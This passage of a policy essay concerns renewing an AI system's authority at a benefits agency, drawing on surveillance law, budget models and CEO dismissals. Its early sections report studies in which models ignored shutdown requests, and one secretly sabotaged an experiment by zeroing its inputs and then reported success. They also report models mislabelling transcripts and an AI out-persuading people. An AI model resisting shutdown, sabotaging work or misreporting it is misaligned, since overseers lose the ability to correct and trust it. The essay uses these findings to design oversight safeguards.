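In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) let models check whether a shutdown request really came from the operator, which removed one source of confusion. They inserted requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the type of session. Four of the seven never exceeded 1.1%, while the worst, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7% in one setting. In the same setting, Claude Fable 5 always complied when it could check the request, but failed to 23% of the time when it couldn't.

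Much apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is giving the order, but not all of it, because some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. Their output often gave finishing the task as the reason. Interrupting a coding session is also much less serious than permanently replacing a model.

A simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a renewal review because it involved a false record. In a fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of a model's ability to reflect on itself. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the experiment's key inputs with zeros, so that the procedure changed nothing, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues had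 searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, and Gemini said in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

Gemini admitted what it had done when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary left out any changes. Reviewers at the benefits agency should ask similar questions, such as whether the version they tested is the one in use. They should also check the answer, since a more capable system might not admit what it did.

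### Persuading the people who decide

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model understands exactly how the prosecutor chose the evidence. Kamenica (2019) calls this a standard assumption in the field, but real people are easier to sway.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

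The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

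The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. But renewal takes only one decision, so an effect that lasts until the head of the agency signs may be enough to secure it.

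In these experiments, the experts did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were online volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome. An official reading an audit may be harder to persuade. The AI still had an advantage among people who knew more about the issue, though it was a little smaller (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

### A public that wants to keep the system

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Paying customers complained, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model.

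Others were attached to GPT-4o itself, which had a people-pleasing style (The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. A third of the posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, 2026). People who post about a lost chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

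OpenAI announced a second retirement of GPT-4o in January 2026, and the campaign against it was better organised than the first. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Supporters threatened to cancel subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, The Free Press Journal reports. More than 20,000 people reportedly signed a petition (National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026)). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February anyway, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand among the paying users who could choose it.

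Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to save itself. OpenAI had made a model that users enjoyed talking to, and they fought to keep it. Their enthusiasm delayed its withdrawal, but OpenAI withdrew it on the second attempt, when users had had six months to adjust and the company had better replacements.

Users' enthusiasm is also a poor measure of whether a system should be kept. If the benefits system approved doubtful claims quickly, it would win thousands of grateful supporters, while the people whose claims lapsed would probably stay silent.

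Public agencies often cultivate supporters. When the charter of the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, was about to expire in 2015, its chairman argued publicly for renewal, and large exporters lobbied for it. Congress let the charter lapse in July but restored it in December.

The law limits such campaigns but still lets the agency communicate. A 1919 US statute bars agencies from spending public money to lobby Congress without authorisation, but officials may still answer questions and make requests through official channels. Texas likewise forbids state agencies to spend appropriated money on influencing legislation but lets them provide information. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken similar restrictions while promoting a water rule. The agency had arranged for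 supporters to share a social media message that didn't identify the agency as its author, and had linked to pages urging people to contact Congress.

Under the Byrd Amendment of 1989, contractors may not use federal money to lobby for the award or renewal of a federal contract, and they generally have to disclose lobbying they pay for with their own money. None of these rules stops satisfied customers from campaigning on their own.

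An AI system could reach more people than most agencies do. The benefits system sends letters about 8,000 claims a week, so a line at the bottom asking claimants to support its renewal would go out more than 400,000 times a year. The mandate can easily ban such a line. A friendly tone could also win support, but the mandate can't ban that, and claimants would be worse off if it did.

### Keeping the delegate out of its own renewal

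The simplest protection is recusal, meaning the delegate and its vendor take no part in the decision. It works even if the delegate is far more persuasive than the people deciding, because they don't hear its arguments. But recusal is harder to enforce for software than for a person, who can leave the room. If the agency's email assistant or search tool runs on the vendor's model, that model may summarise the renewal review even if nobody asks its advice. Engineers would have to block the model's access to the renewal file.

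Recusal also removes the best-informed witness. Suppose examiners find 12 wrongful refusals in their sample, all from one week in March. The vendor may know that a faulty update caused them and that it fixed the update five days later. Without that information, the agency might reject a system that now works well. The agency should therefore let the vendor give evidence but not take part in the decision. Reviewers would send the vendor written questions, publish its answers, and rely only on facts they can check. A word limit would also help, since the AI in Hackenburg's experiments lost its advantage when it had to be brief.

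Fixing the criteria in advance protects the agency from a test chosen to make the system look good. Large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute offer some support for this. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in research may explain part of the drop.

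The agency can publish the criteria as long as reviewers choose the claims afterwards and include enough difficult ones. If the agency depends on the system, its head may relax fixed criteria as soon as the system fails to meet them, so changing them should require someone else's consent.

In an adversarial review, the agency pays someone to argue against renewal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments that people who really disagree stimulate better thinking than people playing devil's advocate. The agency could give the job to examiners who think the agency should automate less and to the second supplier, which would like more of the work. The supplier will argue for replacing its rival but not for fewer automated decisions, so the examiners need their own share of the review's time and money.

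These critics should be able to run their own tests. In the earlier example, 60 systems passed the vendor's test, and 30 of them were unfit. Nearly all of those 30 would fail a test on another 50 difficult claims. Testing would also help against a more capable system, which might win a debate but couldn't change the correct answer to a claim. Paying two examiners for four weeks would cost 16,000.

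Deciders who don't use the system are less likely to be attached to it or to rely on it for their own work. They also know less about what it does well, and they are as open to persuasion as anyone else. People with no experience of AI would be hard to find, but the agency could exclude anyone who has used this system, or another product built on the same model, in the previous six months.

A separate AI could act as another critic. Migliarini and colleagues found that models comparing two systems as neutral evaluators shifted towards the better one as its lead grew. The agency should therefore remove the systems' names from the evidence and use a model from a vendor with no stake in the outcome. Even then, the critic may share the system's blind spots, as Kohli's judges did. Lynch and colleagues also report cases of models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The critic's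 most useful output would be a list of objections, each linked to a claim file that an examiner can open.

The mandate could add four clauses:

33. The suppliers and their models may not choose the tests, summarise the results or draft the decision. They answer reviewers' written questions in at most 2,000 words, and the agency publishes the answers. They may not use messages to claimants or staff to seek support for renewal, and they disclose what they spend on lobbying.
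34. The national auditor sets the criteria before each term begins. The sample includes at least 200 difficult claims, which the auditor draws after the term's decisions are complete. Relaxing a criterion takes the signatures of three key holders.
35. A team of examiners and, where another supplier's system is under review, the second supplier receive money and time to test the system and argue against renewal. Both sides' written cases have the same word limit.
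36. The head of the agency may renew only if three members of a panel of five agree that the system is fit to keep. The auditor chooses the panel from people who have not used the system, or another product built on its model, for six months. They vote on its fitness before anyone tells them what a lapse would cost.

The order in clause 36 matters most when the agency depends on the system. If panel members first hear that ending the grant would leave 8,000 people a week without a decision, they may lower their standard to 30% without noticing. If they vote first on whether the system is fit, the head of the agency may still have to renew the grant, but she can't present the renewal as proof of fitness.

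## Renewing when a lapse would cause disruption

After the panel has voted on whether the AI is fit to keep, the head of the benefits agency learns how much disruption a lapse would cause. A lapse is the reversion point, meaning what happens if no renewal is agreed, so it affects the terms she will accept even if nobody mentions it.

### The worse the fallback, the worse the deal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums in which a committee or official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law usually sets in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

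Suppose the voter whose support decides the result thinks a school should get 100, and she dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 90, she will accept a budget of up to 110. If it is 60, she will accept up to 140. If it is zero and the school would close, she will accept up to 200. In that last case, a superintendent who wants the largest possible budget can get 200, even though the voter still thinks the school should get 100.

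Romer and Rosenthal describe this power as a threat, but it can exist without anyone making a threat. The superintendent may sincerely believe that the school needs the money, and he doesn't control the fallback. In another of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. But if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

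This made them wary of sunset laws, which Congress was considering at the time. If an agency's budget falls to zero without renewal, and most legislators can't accept zero, the agency may be able to demand more than if some funding continued automatically. They thought a fallback above zero would control spending better for programmes that a majority wants to keep.

Their model covers a single vote on one proposal, made by someone who knows exactly what voters will accept. Real principals can make a counter-offer or give themselves more time with a short extension, so a delegate will rarely get everything the model predicts.

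### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up Americans' messages, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress had last renewed the law in 2024, for two years, so it faced a deadline in April 2026. It could not agree on a long renewal and passed two short extensions, the second of which ran until 12 June. In between, the House voted by 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted by 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

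Supporters had warned that a lapse would be dangerous. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the programme (Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026)). Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "a life-or-death issue". The House still rejected another short extension on 11 June, by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. Most Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom President Trump had chosen to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. The law lapsed at the end of the next day.

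Collection continued after the law lapsed because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises the programme for a year at a time, and its authorisation remains valid even if the law expires before the year is up (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Companies that refused to hand over messages still risked fines of $250,000 a day. The court had last approved the programme in March, so the agencies could keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Himes and others doubted that the court's approval was enough without the law, and by mid-July nobody had tested the question in court.

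By then, Congress had turned to other business. According to Banner and Backbone, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign messages collected. This is fairly strong evidence, because he was arguing for renewal and a drop would have helped his case. He said companies might still stop cooperating if Congress waited too long.

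A principal can therefore let an authority lapse even when leaders on both sides call it indispensable. Those leaders may still be right, because Congress has not yet had to do without the intelligence. Johnson's 65% measures how much analysts used the programme, not how well they could have managed with other sources, so it doesn't settle whether they are right.

The lapse also shows that an activity may continue after its legal authority expires. The same could happen at the benefits agency if credentials or scheduled jobs outlast the grant. Congress had provided for collection to continue, but at the agency the cause would probably be an engineer forgetting to revoke the credentials or cancel the jobs.

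### A deadline that helps whoever writes the bill

Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by 20 November. Democrats had just won both chambers and would take control in January. Himes urged Republicans to renew it before then because next year's version would be "very different" (Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026)).

*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some senators wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Anyone who wanted to reject the renewal would then have to vote against the whole defence bill. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer can't change what happens if the proposal is rejected, but combining two decisions can change it. Trump had tried something similar in June, when he said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

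The model may also explain why supporters were in a hurry. As 17 March approaches, a lapse becomes a more serious prospect for them, so they will concede more to whoever writes the bill. In December the writer would probably be someone who wants few changes, but in February it could be someone who insists on warrants.

A rushed renewal would also leave Congress with less evidence. The surveillance court criticised the programme in a March ruling, which the government had still not published by mid-November, two months after the legal deadline (Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*). Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* says agencies had used filtering tools to search for Americans' messages without logging the searches. The FBI's director has told Congress that more than 99% of the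 bureau's searches follow the rules, but that figure can't include searches nobody logged.

### When a lapse does stop the work

In July 2023 the US programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate. Inspectors, who had visited about 160 plants a month, immediately lost the power to enter them, and the government could no longer check the plants' new employees against its terrorist watchlist. Two years later, Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

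Congress has treated flood insurance differently. Since September 2017 it has passed more than 30 short extensions of the federal programme that insures millions of American homes. When the programme lapses, as it did for about six weeks during the 2025 government shutdown, it can't sell new policies. Buyers in flood zones usually need insurance to get a mortgage, so some sales fall through within days, and estate agents and lenders complain. Congress still has not agreed on a long-term reform, although the programme owes the Treasury more than $20 billion.

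A lapse in the chemical programme may be more dangerous, but it only makes a rare disaster somewhat more likely, and most people would not notice. A lapse in the benefits system would be more like one in flood insurance, because 8,000 people would notice within a week. A principal may therefore be too quick to give up an AI that prevents rare accidents, and too slow to give up one that provides an everyday convenience.

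### What a refusal costs the benefits agency

Suppose the agency has no second supplier, and reviewers find that the AI decides 5% of claims wrongly. On average, a wrong decision costs a claimant $500 and a delayed one costs $200. If the grant lapses, 96,000 claims will be delayed over the 12 weeks it takes to install a replacement, costing claimants $19.2 million. If the head of the agency renews the grant for a year, the AI will wrongly decide 20,800 of 416,000 claims, costing claimants $10.4 million.

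She renews, and on these figures she would do so at any error rate up to about 9%. At an error rate of 5%, the vendor could instead raise its price by almost $8.8 million a year before refusing to renew became cheaper, and it would not have to mention a lapse to do so.

With a standby supplier, the backlog would reach only 18,000 claims, and a lapse would cost $3.6 million. The first supplier would be deciding 312,000 claims a year instead of 416,000, so another year of its errors would cost $7.8 million. Refusing to renew would then cost less than renewing, and the first supplier could work that out too. The highest error rate she would tolerate would fall to about 2.3%.

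These figures count only the claims in the backlog at its peak, although later claims may also wait while the agency clears it. Claimants bear most of the harm from both delays and wrong decisions, but a backlog also embarrasses the head of the agency, while many wrong decisions never come to light. She may therefore be even more reluctant to refuse renewal than the figures suggest.

### One year or three

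A lapse disrupts the agency once, but a flawed system makes errors every year. The table compares the total costs, in millions of dollars, over different periods, assuming the replacement gets 1% of claims wrong. It leaves out the suppliers' fees.

| Period | Renew, no standby | Refuse, no standby | Renew, with standby | Refuse, with standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.4 | 21.3 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
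| 2 years | 20.8 | 23.4 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 years | 31.2 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Without a standby, renewing costs less than refusing over one or two years but more over three. If the agency head looks only one year ahead, each year she will compare $10.4 million for renewing with $21.3 million for refusing, and renew. After three years, the errors will have cost $5.8 million more than refusing at the start would have, and she will still have the flawed system. Annual terms give her more chances to refuse, but they also encourage her to count only one year's errors.

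Sometimes a shorter period is the right one. If the vendor will fix the fault in six months, the agency should count six months of errors. But the vendor has a reason to promise a quick repair, so the reviewers should ask how long its earlier repairs took.

### How good service raises the cost

Suppose the AI starts deciding most claims within ten minutes. Landlords begin to accept tenants based on a same-day decision, and charities close the funds that lent money to people waiting for benefits. The same delay now costs a claimant $500 instead of $200.

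Without a standby supplier, a lapse would now cost $48 million, and the agency head would renew even if the AI got 23% of its claims wrong. A standby would reduce the cost of a lapse to $9 million, but that is still more than the $7.8 million cost of another year of errors. The standby therefore no longer makes refusal credible, even though it performs as well as before.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Flood insurance has had a similar effect, because people have bought homes they could not have mortgaged without it. A more capable delegate can make itself useful to more people, and sooner, so the disruption from losing it may grow faster than the agency notices. An outsider would also struggle to tell whether the delegate was entrenching itself or doing its job well.

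The agency can estimate the cost of a lapse each year and expand its fallback as that cost rises, which avoids the perverse alternative of making claimants wait longer so that they depend less on the AI. In this example, if the second supplier could take over in two weeks instead of three, the backlog would reach 12,000 claims and a lapse would cost $6 million, so refusing to renew would be cheaper again.

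### Making it easier to refuse

The agency could have the AI's authority shrink in steps if it isn't renewed. Suppose the weekly limit falls by a quarter for 12 weeks, by half for the next 12, and then to zero. If a replacement is ready after the first 12 weeks, the backlog reaches 24,000 claims instead of 96,000. The delays cost $4.8 million, and the old system's errors during those weeks cost another $1.8 million. Even if the replacement gets 1% of the year's remaining claims wrong, the total is about $8.3 million. Refusing to renew is then cheaper than renewing for a year, even without a standby.

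This gives the agency a fallback above zero, as Romer and Rosenthal preferred. But if the first step is too gentle, nobody will feel urgency. Collection under Section 702 continued in full after June, and Congress soon lost interest. Gradual reduction is also unsuitable when the system has a dangerous fault and the agency should stop it immediately.

An early decision date can prevent a backlog. If the agency head decides 13 weeks before the grant ends, she has time to install a replacement that takes 12 weeks, but not if examiners still have to spend nine months assessing it. The reviewers won't see results from the last quarter of the current term, but they can include the last quarter of the previous term instead. A vendor that knows it has lost the work may neglect it, so the agency should hold back part of the fee until the handover is complete.

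Renewing different powers separately lets a principal refuse one without losing the rest. Much of the dispute over Section 702 was about searching for Americans' messages rather than collecting foreigners'. If the two powers had expired on different dates, Congress could have renewed the collection power while it argued about searches, though this would not have settled the Democrats' objection to Pulte. The House instead put its renewal of Section 702 in the same bill as a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve.

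The benefits agency could renew the AI's power to sort files and approve claims but not its power to refuse them. Examiners would then receive about 800 more claims a week, so the agency would have to hire 20 more examiners. That is expensive but much easier than replacing the whole system.

Each of these options costs money, which the agency may not have when the need arises. It could pay for the standby supplier from a reserve restricted to replacing a supplier or hiring examiners. Cancelling the standby would then free no money for the head of the agency to use elsewhere in her budget.

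Short extensions are the hardest remedy to limit, because each one seems more sensible than a lapse. They also keep the old terms in place, so anyone who likes those terms has a reason to delay. Congress can't reliably limit its own extensions, since it can always pass another law. The agency can limit its extensions more reliably, because its head needs other people's signatures to weaken the mandate.

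However, the 60-day extension in clause 8 halves the AI's weekly limit. Without a standby, that would delay about 34,000 claims and cost claimants $6.9 million. Cutting the limit by a quarter and the vendor's fee by half would be fairer and would give the vendor less reason to hold up a review.

The mandate could add four clauses:

37. The head of the agency decides on renewal at least 13 weeks before the term ends, using a review of the previous 12 months. The national auditor publishes the cost of renewing and of refusing over one year and over three. If refusing costs more over one year, the agency must expand its fallback before the next review.
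38. If she does not renew, the supplier's weekly limit falls by a quarter for 12 weeks after the term ends, by half for the next 12, and then to zero. This replaces the immediate stop in clause 9 unless a fault is dangerous. The supplier's authority ends earlier if a replacement is ready.
39. She decides separately whether to renew the powers to sort files, approve claims and refuse claims. Nobody may make a renewal conditional on an unrelated decision.
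40. During an extension under clause 8, the weekly limit falls by a quarter and the vendor receives half its usual fee. A second extension takes the signatures of four key holders.

The head of the agency might treat the 24 weeks in clause 38 as an extension that nobody has to sign. But unless she has arranged for someone else to do the work, 2,000 people a week will go without a decision for the first 12 weeks, and 4,000 a week after that.

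## Dismissing a leader the organisation depends on

A cheaper fallback makes it easier for the head of the benefits agency to end the AI's authority, but she may still not do it. Company boards are the best-documented example of this reluctance. The boards of most large American companies seldom dismiss the chief executive, even though they can do so at any time and for any reason, sometimes with severance pay.

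### How often boards fire the chief executive

*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) examines whether boards dismiss too few chief executives. Between 1970 and 2006, the largest American companies fired about 2% of theirs each year. Taylor modelled a board that gradually learns how good its chief executive is and can replace that person with someone untested, then calculated how much a dismissal would have to cost for the boards' behaviour to make sense.

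Knowledge at Wharton reports Taylor's estimate that boards acted as if firing a chief executive cost $1.3 billion. The actual cost to the company, including severance, search fees and disruption, was about $300 million. Taylor thinks the other $1 billion reflects either the personal toll on directors, such as time, stress and the loss of an ally, or their caring too little about shareholders' money. Without that extra $1 billion, his model predicts that boards would fire 13% of chief executives a year.

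The dollar figures are uncertain. In his summary, Taylor says only that boards behave as if firing a CEO costs at least $200 million, and he agrees that most of this is not a real cost to shareholders. He also found almost no excess reluctance to fire among boards in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because their directors are more in the public eye. Firing leaders more readily may also deter talented people from taking the job.

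The 2% is probably too low as well. Taylor said so himself, according to Fortune (2011), because his rules didn't count a chief executive who became chairman or retired with six months' notice. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) doesn't try to decide who was fired. It finds that "voluntary" departures rose from 6.8% a year at the best-performing companies to 13.7% at the worst. If they had nothing to do with performance, the two rates would be the same. The paper estimates that 38% to 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had done well, about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced.

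Recent counts disagree even more. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classifies 39.8% of that year's departures from a broad group of American companies as forced. The executive recruiter Russell Reynolds Associates counts 9% of departures from large companies worldwide as removals by the board (People Matters). Boards evidently prefer exits that don't have to be called dismissals.

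Boards may also be most cautious about dismissing a leader when their industry is changing fastest. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* reports that departures of technology chief executives fell from 40 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, while departures across all industries reached a record. One of the firm's consultants explained that boards found a change of leader unsettling when so much else was changing.

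### Bad luck and bad performance

Boards may also dismiss the wrong people. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and classified 875 as forced. Boards were twice as likely to fire their chief executive when their industry's performance was at the 10th percentile as when it was at the 90th, although no single executive controls an industry. The effect came mostly from executives who were doing worse than their peers, many of whom boards fired only when the industry was also doing badly.

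Jenter and Kanaan offer several possible reasons. Boards may mistake bad luck for bad management, but a downturn may also reveal weaknesses that went unnoticed in good times, or require different skills. In an industry with few companies, one executive's decisions may also affect other companies' results.

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, doubt that the pattern exists. They found it only when they measured returns and classified departures in particular ways. One common method, for instance, relies on press reports and otherwise on age, counting an executive who leaves at 59 as fired and one who leaves at 60 as retired. Journalists may also be quicker to call a departure forced when results are poor. But under nearly every method, Fee and colleagues found that boards were more likely to replace executives whose own companies did badly.

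The benefits agency can separate luck from performance more easily than a board can, because it can assign claims to its two suppliers at random and compare their error rates. Suppose the first supplier's error rate rises from 2% to 4% after a new housing law takes effect. If the second supplier's rate rises just as much, the law is probably the cause. If the second supplier's rate stays at 2%, the first has a problem. The comparison would miss a flaw that both systems share, so the agency still needs a minimum standard for both.

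### Investments that suit the incumbent

Executives can also make their own dismissal more expensive through "manager-specific investments", which are worth more under the current manager than under any replacement. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) gives the main example of a railway company with spare cash, whose chief executive is good at running railways and can either upgrade the railway or pay the cash out to shareholders.

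Suppose the upgrade costs $100 million and is worth $95 million if the leader stays but only $75 million under the best replacement. If he stays, shareholders lose $5 million on it. But once the company has spent the money, it would lose $20 million by replacing him, and he can use that in pay negotiations. If he obtains half of that amount in extra pay, he gains $10 million and shareholders are $15 million worse off in total. If he owns 1% of the shares, his part of that loss is only $150,000.

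This works only if the investment is hard to reverse. Hiring extra staff doesn't protect a manager, because his successor can dismiss them. Building a specialised plant might, because it may be worth little to anyone else.

None of this requires misconduct. The chief executive may sincerely love railways, and the board may approve the upgrade because he knows more about them than it does. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments building on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders. They also admit that a simpler explanation, that managers invest in whatever they like, would be very hard to disprove.

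Loyalty can have the same effect as a specialised plant. If a manager has personally promised his best staff promotions, they may leave when he does. Shleifer and Vishny mention that Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left.

A vendor can make similar investments with a customer's money. Suppose the benefits agency has $1 million to make its archive easier to search. The vendor proposes an index that only its model can read, which would save $1.3 million. An ordinary index would save $1.2 million with any supplier. The vendor's engineers may honestly recommend their own index, and it is the better choice if the vendor stays. But if there is more than about an 8% chance that the agency will replace the vendor before the savings begin, the ordinary index is worth more on average. It also leaves the agency in a stronger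 position in the next contract negotiation.

Shleifer and Vishny suggest two remedies that could be adapted to vendors. A company can limit how much its managers invest, and it can promise them generous severance pay, so that they have less reason to make themselves irreplaceable. A fixed payment to a vendor that hands over its work properly might have the same effect, but it would also add to the cost of dismissing the vendor.

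### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary, but no investor had a seat on the board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could remove the other two.

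On the evening of Thursday 16 November, directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At about noon the next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Courthouse News) but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned that evening.

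On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety. Investors pressed for Altman's return. They couldn't outvote the board, but the dismissal had put in doubt an upcoming sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati joined the effort to bring him back. When the talks failed, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

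By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for them all. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman became chief executive again, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat.

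### Too little power, or too little preparation?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the investigation. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to that summary, the firm concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that they had the authority to do so, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm also criticised them for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

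More evidence emerged from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission, which went to trial in April 2026 (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). Sutskever had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also collected evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception (Quartz (2026)). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Toner said a pattern of behaviour led to the dismissal, and that she first learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto (2026)).

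On one reading, the board never had the power it appeared to have. It had formal authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave, and the company relied on Microsoft for money and computers. Microsoft's offer meant employees would lose little by leaving. A better explanation from the board would not have restored a share sale that was worth millions of dollars to some of them.

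On the other reading, the directors had a case but failed to prepare it. They had spent time gathering evidence but told the staff almost nothing. Their first interim chief executive lasted two days. During that time, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)). In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

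The staff were probably less loyal to Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought bringing Altman back was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart, according to trial coverage republished by SarkariForms. A board with a credible plan for keeping the company together might have won over people like her.

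But preparing would also have been risky. Toner has said that the directors kept quiet because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. If each person they consulted had a 5% chance of letting it slip, telling four people would have created a 19% risk of a leak, and telling 20 a 64% risk. The directors could probably have recruited a committed successor, and perhaps secured Microsoft's neutrality, by telling very few people. They could hardly have won over the staff in advance, so they needed a convincing explanation ready for Friday afternoon. It is impossible to know whether that would have been enough, but they had little to lose by trying.

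### Tesla pays to keep its chief executive

Being hard to replace can also benefit a leader when nobody is trying to dismiss him. On 6 November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a new pay award for Elon Musk, with more than 75% of votes in favour. He could receive about 424 million shares in 12 stages over ten years, worth about $1 trillion if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets demanding targets for profits, cars and robots.

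Before the vote, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected the award. Musk had also said he would be uncomfortable developing AI and robots at Tesla without about 25% of the votes. Two leading firms that advise shareholders on how to vote recommended rejecting the award.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager's pay depends on how much better the company would do under him than under the best alternative. Tesla's board in effect argued that the difference was enormous. The board may have been right, and Musk gets none of these shares unless Tesla's value rises a great deal. But the vote can't show whether shareholders thought the award was a fair price for his work or feared their shares would fall if he left.

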